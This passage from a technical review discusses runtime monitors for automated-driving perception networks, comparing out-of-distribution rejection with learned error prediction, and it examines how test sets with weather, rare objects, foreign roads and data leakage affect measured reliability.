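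In the verification data, the monitor also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. The added misses were spread unevenly across the three simulated people in these data, none of whom was in the training data. At all distances together, the monitor added 13 misses for a woman in business clothes, 203 for a child and 2,546 for a male construction worker. The detector had recognised the construction worker in all but 54 images, so it had generalised well to him, but the monitor then rejected many of its correct detections.

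Part of this comes from the monitor's design. The reconstruction error depends on the image, not on whether the detector was right, and once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames. The monitor is also active only for objects at least 10 metres away, because its results at closer range were too unreliable. A better outlier score might avoid some of these problems. But any score that measures only unfamiliarity can reject a correctly detected person who is unusual, and cars regularly encounter construction workers.

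SMIRK also complicates the argument that rejection is the cautious choice. Abstaining is cautious in a system that watches the driver, where it can trigger a safety intervention, but in SMIRK, rejecting the detection means that the car does not brake. Developers therefore have to work out what the vehicle will do without the rejected output before they can call rejection safe.

### What a vehicle does after a rejection

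SMIRK has an easy fallback because a human is driving. At high levels of automation, as Henriksson notes, the system is responsible for the fallback. One objection to rejecting inputs at these levels is that the car can't stop perceiving the road when a monitor rejects the camera's input. At 100 km/h, it travels 28 metres every second. Even to pull over, it has to detect where the lane ends and what is behind it.

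Supporters reply that a vehicle should respond to a rejected prediction by driving more cautiously, not by shutting down. According to Henriksson and colleagues, rejection marks a prediction as uncertain but does not remove the risk, and the vehicle should then proceed more carefully. Ranjbar and colleagues agree, and cite earlier work in which a novelty score led to more conservative driving.

This reply addresses the simplest form of the objection. If the monitor rejects single pixels or objects, the vehicle can still use the rest of the scene and treat the rejected areas as possible obstacles. How well this works depends on which parts the monitor rejects, which coverage does not measure. A segmentation network can meet a 50% coverage requirement with sky and buildings while the monitor rejects the road ahead.

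The reply is also incomplete as an engineering proposal, because Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how large a novelty score should lead to which driving action. Without such a rule, nobody can calculate whether the extra caution makes the vehicle safer. A car that slows down on a motorway for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and false alarms would cause such slowdowns even on roads the network handles well.

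After rejecting a network's prediction, a system can keep perceiving by passing the input to another network. Henriksson and two colleagues tried this in 2021 on KITTI images with partly hidden pedestrians. When the monitor rejected a prediction from the main pedestrian detector, a smaller specialised network took over, and performance improved. This helps only if the second network is more reliable than the first on the rejected input, for example because its developers trained it on hidden pedestrians. If neither network was trained on snow, the second network's prediction for a snowy street has the same weakness as the first's.

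Henriksson and colleagues propose dealing with lasting conditions before the vehicle is on the road. Developers would divide the operational design domain into parts, find those in which the network fails its requirement, and collect more data or add safety measures for them. If neither is enough for a part, they would remove it from the domain. A car whose domain excludes snow should not set out in a snowstorm, so its monitor would mainly have to deal with snow that starts during the drive.

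## The case for predicting errors instead of distance

Other researchers object that a monitor based on distance measures the wrong thing. A vehicle is in danger when its perception model gives a wrong output, such as a clear road where a pedestrian is standing. Models make such errors on familiar frames, and they often get unfamiliar frames right. On this view, a monitor should predict whether the current output is wrong, and use the frame's novelty only if it helps with that prediction.

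A frame can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the output can be correct or wrong. The table shows what happens in each of the four cases if a monitor rejects frames by distance alone.

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frame | The monitor accepts it, and the vehicle uses a good output | The monitor accepts it, and the error reaches the planner |
| Unfamiliar frame | The monitor rejects it, and the vehicle loses a good output | The monitor rejects it and stops the error |

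The simulated construction worker in the SMIRK tests was an unfamiliar input that the detector usually recognised correctly, but the autoencoder rejected many of the detections.

Perception models also often give wrong outputs on familiar frames. Ferreira and colleagues list these errors as a separate threat and note that the best model on the Cityscapes leaderboard at the time had an mIoU of 84.5%. It lost the other 15.5 points on test images much like the training images. A distance monitor is designed to accept most such frames.

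Distance works best for objects of a new class. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly, so rejecting the frog never discards a correct output. Under covariate shift, rejection can discard many correct outputs, because the right label is still among the model's classes and the model may well predict it.

### Out-of-model-scope inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned this objection into a definition. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs it gets right:

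D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. An input is out-of-model-scope if it lies outside D_f, and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Scope depends on the particular model, so a frame can move in or out of scope when developers replace or retrain the network. Whether a frame is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data.

They describe OOD detection as a substitute for predicting errors, based on the belief that a model has learned what its training data contain. One problem is that the training distribution has no clear boundary. In their example, a network classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear whether the images from the first step, most of which the network still classified correctly, should count as out-of-distribution.

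Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is a similar set with 100 classes, and the house numbers of SVHN. They paired each dataset with nine sets of outliers:

- three sets of images from classes the model did not know;
- three sets of altered test images (brightened, blurred or pixelated);
- three sets of adversarial images, with small changes designed to make the model fail.

With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

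They first asked how safe a model would be with a perfect OOD detector, which they could simulate because they knew which set each image came from. When the outliers were new classes, the detector's median recall, the share of the model's errors it caught, was below 93%. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images, and the detector also rejected many correct outputs on them. They conclude that very good OOD detection results can make a model seem safer than it is.

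These recall figures depend on how common outliers are in the test, and outliers are rare in driving. Suppose a model gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, and a test contains 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. The model makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. If the test contains only 100 images of new classes, the model makes 730 errors and the same detector catches 14%.

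Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and energy. Monitors that were better at detecting outliers were not reliably better at detecting errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but this advantage did not show in the OOD results. For the other monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the thresholds with the best F1 scores, which an engineer could not know before deployment.

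The last experiment removed misclassified images from the data used to fit a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all the training images treats these 127 as examples of safe input. In a plot of the network's features, they lay far from the rest of their class, so the boxes had to be larger to include them. Removing misclassified images raised Outside-the-Box's average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision, the share of rejected outputs that were wrong, stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test found a slight loss. The gain is small, but the change only requires checking the network's outputs against the labels.

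All these images are small photographs or digits, so the percentages do not apply to street scenes. Some driving research uses the same test of success, including Henriksson and colleagues' comparison of three Cityscapes networks.

### How engineers train an error monitor

The monitors in those experiments learned only what ordinary inputs look like. Other monitors learn from recorded failures. Researchers call this introspection, a term that also covers monitors using confidence scores or disagreements between sensors, according to the review by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. The usual procedure has four steps:

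1. Engineers train the perception model and freeze it.
2. They run it on annotated recordings and label each frame "error" or "no error" by comparing the output with the annotations.
3. They save the model's internal activations for each frame and train a second, smaller network to predict the label from them.
4. They test this second network on recordings that neither network has seen.

On the road, the second network needs only the activations that the perception model already computes. An alarm can trigger the same fallback actions as a distance-based rejection.

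Frames with errors are usually rarer than frames without, so a network could score well in training by always predicting "no error". *LFA* (2026), which monitors camera-based detectors on KITTI and BDD100K, counters this by giving each error frame a weight equal to the number of error-free frames divided by the number of error frames. With 900 error-free frames and 100 error frames, each error frame counts nine times as much as an error-free one.

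### Detectors moved between KITTI, BDD100K and Waymo

*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) is an early driving study that used a different dataset for each stage. The researchers trained an object detector on one dataset, ran it on a second to collect its errors and train a monitor, and tested both on a third. The detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, are now old.

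Faster R-CNN, trained on KITTI, scored 66.0 mAP on that dataset but 44.8 on BDD100K and 44.0 on Waymo, which gave the monitor plenty of errors to learn from. The monitor used activations from all the convolutional layers of the detector's feature extractor over ten consecutive frames to predict which of five bands the window's mAP fell in. Rahman and colleagues chose windows because mAP can jump between neighbouring frames for trivial reasons. They counted any window with an mAP below 0.4 as a failure.

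The monitor detected these failures with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 across four combinations of datasets and two detectors. A monitor that used only the last layer reached at most 0.75, and one that used the confidence and overlap of the predicted boxes reached at most 0.65. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the full monitor caught between 88% and 95% of the failures. These figures are approximate, because the published AUROC for one combination is 0.873, but its published hit and false alarm rates imply at least 0.889.

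The study shows that a monitor can recognise failures on a dataset it did not train on. But this monitor learned from a detector running on data outside its own training set, so the monitor's training examples probably included the kind of errors that a change of city or camera causes. A monitor trained on the dataset used to train the detector might not do as well.

### A monitor that explains errors by weather and image quality

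A network that monitors a detector's activations can raise an alarm but cannot show an engineer what is wrong with the scene. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead built a monitor from readable rules. It needs no access to the detector's internals because its inputs are BDD100K's labels for weather, road type and time of day, and measurements of each image's brightness, contrast, clarity and blur.

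The monitor sorts these conditions into groups, each centred on a typical example p, called a prototype. New conditions o belong to a group to the degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ measures the spread of the group. Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ. The groups are "fuzzy" because a frame can belong partly to several of them. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object. Training takes one frame at a time, so developers can continue it after they retrain the detector.

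Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images with the detector YOLOv5 and obtained ten groups. The rules predicted reliable detection in eight. The other two were a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night, and a city street on an overcast day with particular values of brightness and contrast. The researchers listed both as excluded conditions in a description of the operational design domain. The night-time exclusion is easy to understand, but the reason for the overcast one is less clear and may be something the monitor does not measure, such as crowded traffic.

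They then tested the rules as a monitor on 2,626 other images, 87% of which fell inside the permitted domain. They compared it with standard classifiers trained on the same conditions and with a monitor that raised alarms at random. The table gives the results as shares of frames.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
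| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The abstract claims a better increase in safety than other monitors while keeping the detector available, but only the claim about availability fits these figures. The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered with correct outputs because it rarely raised an alarm. It caught about 4% of the errors, while random alarms caught half. The detector still missed an object in roughly 40% of the frames, so there was plenty of room for a larger gain. This contradicts Salvi and colleagues' explanation that the gain was low because the permitted domain had already excluded the worst conditions and left little to improve.

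The caught and missed errors should also add up to the same total in every row, because every row uses the same detector. But the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

In a further test, the only error counted was missing a stopped car ahead. Such misses occurred in about 0.5% of frames, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them. A neural network caught most, but it also rejected correct outputs in 77% of frames. Conditions such as weather seem to be poor predictors of whether the detector will miss an object in a given frame. The monitor's fuzzy rules are more useful before deployment, when engineers decide where a detector may operate.

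### Missed objects on nuScenes

*TRIM*, the newest of these monitors, checks a lidar detector for missed objects. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used CenterPoint, a standard 3D detector, on nuScenes. They count a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. An object is missed if no predicted box of the same class has its centre within 3 metres of the object's centre. Detections of objects that aren't there ("ghost" objects) do not count, so TRIM covers only one kind of wrong output. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or about 15%, were errors.

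The detector's activations form many channels, each a grid of numbers covering the scene. TRIM reduces each channel to five values: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 channels from two early stages of the detector, giving 1,920 values per frame. A small network takes the values from four consecutive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability of an error. Its training set contained 22,507 frames, of which 3,040 were errors.

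Yatbaz and colleagues compared TRIM with two simpler monitors. The confidence monitor raises an alarm when the detector's highest box score is low. The nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance from a frame's activations to those of the 50 closest error-free training frames. In the table, each monitor's threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors. The last two columns are calculated from the published false alarm rates and the number of error frames.

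| Monitor | AUROC | Error-free frames rejected | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% | 4% | 17% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 87.4% | 11% | 7% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% | 16% | 5% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% | 21% | 4% |

Confidence was worse than chance at predicting errors. An object the detector misses may leave no box to score, and frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score. Rejecting nearly all frames based on confidence would therefore have slightly raised the risk in the remaining frames, from 15% to 17%.

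Distance predicted errors better than chance, consistent with studies in which perception errors rise with distance, but learning from errors worked better. In the fairest comparison, both methods used the same activations from a single frame, with all 3,200 values from three stages of the detector. The nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.617, and a network trained on error labels had 0.679. The reference set for the nearest-neighbour monitor already contained only error-free frames, as Guérin and colleagues advise.

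The test suits error prediction because most frames in this part of nuScenes were recorded close to a training frame. A distance monitor therefore has little novelty to find, but the detector still makes errors in 15% of frames. This also limits what the test can show, because it includes few of the unfamiliar conditions that distance monitors are meant for.

TRIM is also far from usable as an alarm by itself. To catch half of the errors, it has to reject 24% of the error-free frames, and this lowers the risk only from 15% to about 11%. At 99% recall, every version rejected more than 90% of the error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as a low-compute extra signal for a larger system. Its final network takes about 0.16 milliseconds per prediction, not counting the time to extract the activations.

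The monitor can give some warning of errors. When trained to predict them half a second ahead, it had an AUROC of 0.697, about the same as for the current frame, and this fell to 0.687 at 1.5 seconds. Part of this performance may come from errors that persist, since a detector that misses a car now will probably still miss it half a second later.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Guérin and colleagues prefer their definition partly because it avoids the vague boundary of OOD. That advantage holds for image classification, where a label is either right or wrong. But a segmentation network gets some pixels wrong in almost every frame, so under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every frame is out of scope.

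Driving studies have to choose how large an error must be to count. Rahman and colleagues chose an mAP below 0.4 over ten frames, and Yatbaz and colleagues chose one missed object in a corridor ahead of the car. The choice affects the results. TRIM's AUROC rose as Yatbaz and colleagues reduced the allowed distance between box centres from 4 metres to 1.

An error in one frame may also be harmless. In the safety case that Salvi and colleagues use, a tracker drops a detected car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after five more. A monitor that raises an alarm at every missed detection would interrupt the vehicle far more often than safety requires. Designers can at least define an error in a way that takes such facts into account. Distance from the training data is unrelated to them, since a cloud and a pedestrian can be equally far from it.

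### Errors that nobody has recorded

Supporters of distance monitors reply that an error monitor is itself a trained model. It learns from recorded and annotated errors and may fail on new ones. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) supports error prediction but acknowledges this limit. Its monitor predicts errors accurately on inputs from its training distribution but is prone to mistakes on others. An error monitor trained on dry streets was not trained on the activations that snow produces, so it may fail to flag a wrong output on a snowy street.

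As a remedy, the paper proposes that robots collect training data automatically wherever they operate, without human annotators. This leaves fewer unfamiliar conditions but does not help when a robot first encounters one, such as a snowstorm. The monitor also needs retraining whenever the perception model changes, although a brief update should be enough after small changes, according to the paper.

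Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Three of the five researchers also wrote the original argument against OOD detection. The team tested both kinds of monitor on a system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a small YOLOv5 detector on synthetic images and ran it on 2,212 ordinary test images and on corrupted copies of them.

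The distance monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training set. The error monitor draws boxes around the internal features of correct detections and rejects detections whose features fall outside those boxes. The table gives shares of all images, and each monitor's cell shows the errors it caught, followed by the correct outputs it rejected.

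| Test images | Errors without a monitor | Distance monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the error monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs as the other did. Under heavy noise, the detector failed on most images, and the error monitor caught few of the failures. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model it checks, so anything that disturbs the model can also disturb the monitor.

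The distance monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. It also missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur, so a simple distance measure can overlook a harmful corruption. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This argument is easier to accept for a noisy sensor than for fog, which can last for hours.

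The experiment does not test monitors such as TRIM. Its error monitor was trained only on correct detections, and its images show runways instead of streets. A monitor trained on failures under noise would probably have caught more of those failures.

Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence. The first checks whether the aircraft is within its permitted operating conditions, the second rejects images unlike the training data, and the third looks for errors on the remaining images. On ordinary images, the three together caught nearly half of the errors but rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

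Another option is to use a single detector for both problems. *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (2023) presents one that flags both misclassified pixels and unfamiliar objects, and tests it on Cityscapes and Fishyscapes. In the paper's example images, it separated both from correct pixels more accurately than the detectors it was compared with. But it still had difficulty with heavy artificial snow, where the segmentation becomes very imprecise.

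Engineers can also use distance to predict errors. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), they first decide how large a perception error the vehicle's controller can tolerate, then use an OOD detector to predict when the error will exceed that limit. An alarm therefore signals a predicted error too large for the controller, and engineers can judge the detector by whether the actual error exceeded the limit.

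## The case for keeping outliers in the test set

Engineers can judge a monitor only on a test set in which the perception model sometimes fails, and ordinary test sets contain few of the frames that cause the worst failures. Some researchers therefore want test sets to include snow, accidents, foreign streets and faulty cameras, and want the model's errors on those frames to count in its reported reliability. In their view, a developer who drops such frames, or never collects them, reports the model's reliability in easier conditions than the vehicle will meet.

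By 2019, networks scored well on datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes, whose training and test images come from the same distribution. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, considered these datasets mostly solved. Even Mapillary Vistas, a larger and more varied street dataset with images from around the world, lacked crashed vehicles, rubble, fallen trees and people in unusual poses. Bevandić and colleagues argued that a test set should include moderate shifts such as bad weather, exceptional situations such as accidents, and objects or whole images that have nothing to do with driving.

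Outliers are worth keeping because a test set can easily contain too few of them. If a condition occurs in one frame in a thousand, a random set of 500 frames has a 61% chance of containing none. Real test sets are more likely to miss rare conditions, because their frames come from few recordings. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues report in *WildDash* (2018) that the Cityscapes validation set consists of only three image sequences. If a condition affects one drive in a hundred, three random drives have a 97% chance of missing it.

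Including rare frames at their natural rate does little to show how a model performs on them. Suppose a model fails on 5% of ordinary frames and 60% of snowy ones, and 1% of frames are snowy. The overall error is 5.55%, compared with 5% without the snowy frames. To measure performance in snow, the test set needs a much larger share of snowy frames than ordinary driving produces.

### WildDash and its hazard labels

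Zendel and colleagues started from a published checklist of more than 1,000 things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept the entries relevant to segmenting a single street image and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure, a dirty windscreen, particles in the air (fog, rain or snow) and unusual road surfaces. They then searched dashcam videos on YouTube for frames showing these hazards, aiming for a mix of countries, road types and seasons. They selected 70 frames for a public validation set and 141 for a hidden test set from about 1,800 candidates. Every frame has a label of "none", "low" or "high" for each hazard.

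Three networks of the same design were each trained on a different set of images. The Cityscapes set and the smaller Vistas set were about equal in size, and the larger Vistas set had 18,000 images. The table gives the mIoU of each network.

| Training images | Cityscapes | Vistas | WildDash test | WildDash negative frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Vistas, smaller set | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
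| Vistas, larger set | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

The network trained on Cityscapes lost three quarters of its score on WildDash. But it also lost half on Vistas, which consists mostly of clear daytime scenes, so new places and cameras, rather than visual hazards, account for much of the drop. The network trained on Vistas gives a better idea of what the difficult frames add, because it had trained on varied streets. Its score still fell from 50.2 on Vistas to 27.4 on WildDash.

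The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Replacing Cityscapes with a Vistas set of similar size added 12 points on the WildDash test, while using the larger Vistas set added only 2.4 more. Bevandić and colleagues found a larger gap on the WildDash validation images, where training on Cityscapes gave an mIoU of 11.1 and training on Vistas gave 47.2.

These results come from old networks, and later ones did better. *MSeg* (2021) reports 48.3% on the original WildDash leaderboard for a network trained only on a combination of other datasets. That network outscored others that were trained on WildDash's validation set.

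WildDash is unusual in having negative frames. The original test has 15, including an aquarium, an anthill, an upside-down street scene and pure sensor noise. A network should not be expected to find road-scene classes in an image that contains none, so the benchmark accepts "invalid" as a correct answer for these frames. Where a legitimate label exists, as in the upside-down street, it accepts that too.

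Keeping outliers in the test set changes what the score rewards. Cityscapes leaves pixels of unknown classes out of the evaluation, so a network loses nothing by labelling an unknown object as road. On an ordinary benchmark, a network always loses points by abstaining and can only gain by guessing. If the test includes negative frames, a network earns credit for detecting input it was not trained to handle. Bevandić and colleagues trained their networks with unrelated ImageNet pictures as outlier examples and scored up to 54.3% on the negative frames, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier entry they list. Keeping outliers in the test is therefore compatible with rejecting them on the road, as long as the test also counts the ordinary content that the system rejects.

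In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) replaced the original WildDash with WildDash 2. It has 5,032 driving scenes from more than 150 countries, including over 2,000 from regions that earlier datasets had neglected, such as Africa and Oceania. The hidden test set has 776 frames, 144 of them negative frames. They made sure that no two frames overlap directly in appearance or context.

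WildDash 2 mainly tests panoptic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and also separates individual cars and people. The metric is panoptic quality:

PQ = (sum of IoU over matched regions) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

A predicted region matches an annotated region of the same class if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5. True positives (TP) are the matches, false positives (FP) are predicted regions without a match, and false negatives (FN) are annotated regions without a match.

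A network trained on Vistas reached a PQ of 35.1% on the Vistas validation images and 37.6% on WildDash 2, but the paper describes a reduction in performance on WildDash 2. These two scores can't show whether the WildDash 2 images are harder, because Vistas has many more classes than the 26 in the WildDash 2 test, which makes the Vistas task harder for a separate reason. The comparison between frames with and without each hazard is better evidence.

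A copy of the WildDash leaderboard from April 2026 lists only three entries for this task. The best had a PQ of 32.4% on driving scenes and 15.1% on negative frames. Two of the three use a network from 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

### Weather, rare objects and artificial damage

A drop in score between two datasets reflects differences in streets, cameras and annotation rules as well as weather. ACDC reduces this problem because it contains images taken in normal conditions as well as in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, so a developer can compare conditions within one dataset. According to the WildDash 2 paper, ACDC also records the uncertainty that comes with particular viewing conditions. This matters for fair scoring because a network should not lose points for failing to label something that fog also hid from the annotators.

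CODA focuses on rare objects rather than whole-frame conditions. Bogdoll and colleagues describe how its makers chose the 1,500 frames in the original version. For 1,057 of them, the makers took clusters of lidar points that did not match a known object, located them in the camera image, and discarded those that an object detector could classify. People then checked the remaining candidates and added others by hand, keeping objects that might block the vehicle and objects outside the usual categories. The makers found the other 443 frames by looking through uncommon classes in the existing KITTI and nuScenes labels.

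This procedure finds rare objects efficiently, but it also removes the objects that the filtering detector could recognise. This is partly why a similar detector will do badly on CODA-ONCE, the part selected this way. The result shows that such failures exist, but it overstates how often the detector fails on rare objects in general. Most objects in the original version are also at the side of the road, out of the vehicle's path.

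The original CODA is also limited as a reliability test because it labels only the anomalies, so it can't show whether a detector that missed a strange trailer also missed the ordinary cars beside it. A 2022 extension labels common objects as well and adds 4,884 frames. Detectors can often miss unfamiliar objects. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the ordinary detector missed about three quarters of the obstacles on the road.

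Artificially corrupting footage gives a cleaner comparison because the street stays the same. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) filmed driving in Michigan on two days in April 2026 and selected ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each. He then applied 12 kinds of corruption to each clip, including fog, glare, motion blur and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. Each frame in the resulting 600 clips lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original.

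DRIVE-C has no boxes or masks around objects, however, so developers must annotate it before they can use it to calculate a detector's accuracy. They could compare the detections in a corrupted clip with those in the clean one, but this measures consistency and would count a car missed in both as agreement. The published experiment instead tested whether a network could estimate a "sensor health" value, which Aher had calculated from the type and severity of the corruption. The correlation between the network's estimates and these values was 0.34 overall and 0.77 for underexposure. For sensor noise it was −0.16, so the network could not tell weak noise from strong.

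Ten clips also cover very few streets, and artificial weather may differ from real weather. In tests by Keser and colleagues, for example, the best monitor was less reliable in real rain than in synthetic rain. Paired clips are useful for finding out which kind of damage harms a model, but they are weak evidence of how well the model will work in a real storm.

### Testing in another country

Most driving datasets come from one region, so an ordinary split tests a model on roads and vehicles from the country it was trained in. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested lidar and stereo-camera 3D detectors on datasets they weren't trained on and saw large drops in accuracy. The main cause was that cars differ in size between regions, and the detectors had learned the sizes of the cars in their training data.

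An example shows why this lowers the score so much. Suppose a detector finds an American car that is 4.7 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high. It centres the box exactly on the car but gives it European dimensions of 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres. The predicted box lies inside the real one, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 9.4 to 15.2 cubic metres, or 0.62. If a correct detection needs an IoU of 0.7, a common requirement for cars, the benchmark counts this as both a missed car and a false detection. The detector has found the car, although a planner that relies on the box would place the bumper 40 centimetres too far away.

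Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adjusting for the average car size in the new region, for instance by resizing the cars in the training data and retraining the detector. The correction did not require annotated frames from the new country.

The result strengthens the argument for foreign test frames, since a test in Germany alone would not have revealed the problem. It also shows that performance can drop sharply even when the model still recognises what is in front of it. Camera models have other difficulties abroad. For example, the three Cityscapes networks that Henriksson and colleagues tested had difficulty on BDD100K, where box sizes play no part.

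### Test frames that are too familiar

Measured reliability can also be too high if the test frames are too similar to the training frames. This problem, called data leakage, occurs when individual frames are split at random between the two sets.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues deliberately introduced leakage in *D-LeDe* (2025) to see how much it can raise a score. They used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 images from seven separate recordings in and around Silicon Valley, with five recordings for training and two, containing 1,790 images, for testing. They trained YOLOv7, a standard object detector, and then copied a random tenth of the test images into the training set, removing the same number of original images to keep its size constant. They repeated this ten times with different random choices, averaged the results, and continued in steps of a tenth until the training set contained every test image.

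| Share of test images copied into training | mAP on the test images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.595 |
| 50% | 0.760 |
| 100% | 0.835 |

The same detector therefore scored 0.486 or 0.835 on the same test images, depending only on whether it had trained on them. Copying just the first tenth of those images into the training set raised the score by 0.109, probably because an image from a slow drive is almost identical to the frames before and after it.

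The last row is an extreme case because the training set includes the test images themselves. A random split puts only near-copies of them in the training set, so it would probably inflate the score by less. Babu and colleagues never tested a random split of Cirrus, so the experiment does not measure how much less.

The researchers did find signs of leakage in KITTI. They trained on the first 5,231 annotated images and tested on the other 2,250, but almost identical images can be thousands of file numbers apart, so they could end up on opposite sides of the split. The researchers gave each image a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. The hashes were identical in 851 pairs of one training image and one test image. More than 27,000 pairs were close enough to count as similar, compared with 47 in the original split of Cirrus.

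When Babu and colleagues copied KITTI test images into the training set, the score rose only from 0.852 to 0.921, and the first tenth of the images added 0.004. They take this small gain as a sign that the split already leaks. A high starting score also leaves less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference between KITTI and Cirrus. The first tenth removed 21% of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score on Cirrus and less than 3% on KITTI. They do not report a KITTI score after separating the similar images, so the size of the inflation there is unknown.

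Separate recordings can also leak training data into the test set if they pass through the same places, as the nuScenes sequences do. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, some lane-map models lost more than 45 points when the training and test areas no longer overlapped, so a large part of their original score came from memorised streets.

The same mistake can occur even in a new dataset built for robustness. Aher splits DRIVE-C into development and test halves of 305 clips each, with all ten scenes in both. Tuning on the development half therefore exposes a network to every street in the test half, so its test score measures how well it handles another corruption of a familiar scene.

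Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, took steps to keep test images unfamiliar. Their dataset covers ten kinds of object, including cars, but is not a driving dataset. They searched the internet for objects with an unusual shape, texture, background or weather, using search terms such as "car+hotdog", and discarded images that were unusual in several ways at once. Three annotators then checked all the training images and removed any that were too similar to the unusual test images. The team also split the data so that the object shapes and 3D orientations in the training images did not overlap with those in the test images.

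An older detector, Faster R-CNN, had a mean average precision of 72.6% on ordinary test images from this dataset. The score fell to 62.4% for unusual orientations, 50.7% for unusual weather, 35.6% for unusual backgrounds, and 26.1% for unusual backgrounds and orientations combined. Image classifiers, by contrast, lost more accuracy from unusual weather than from unusual backgrounds, so a classifier's result in snow does not reliably predict a detector's.

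Zhao and colleagues do not give scores from before they removed the similar training images, so the effect of the removal alone is unclear. Removing them may also make the tested model worse than the one that goes into the car, because a developer would normally keep every useful training image, including those that resemble the test images. The score then measures how well the training method works on unfamiliar images, not how reliable the finished product is. For driving data, it is easier to set aside whole recordings from separate places before training begins, which removes most near-copies without anyone inspecting every image.

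### The objection from representativeness

Critics can accept all this and still object to a test set full of rare frames. A reliability figure is supposed to estimate how a vehicle will perform on the road, and a test set with snow in half its frames does not match normal driving conditions. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) notes that WildDash is designed to cover cases likely to make vision models fail, not to represent typical driving.

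The objection is correct about the average. If e_g is the model's error in group g and w_g is that group's share of the test frames, then

overall error = Σ_g w_g · e_g

The model that fails on 5% of ordinary frames and 60% of snowy ones has an overall error of 32.5% on a test with equal numbers of both. This figure does not match the error rate on any actual road, and the organisers could have produced almost any figure between 5% and 60% by changing the proportion of snowy frames.

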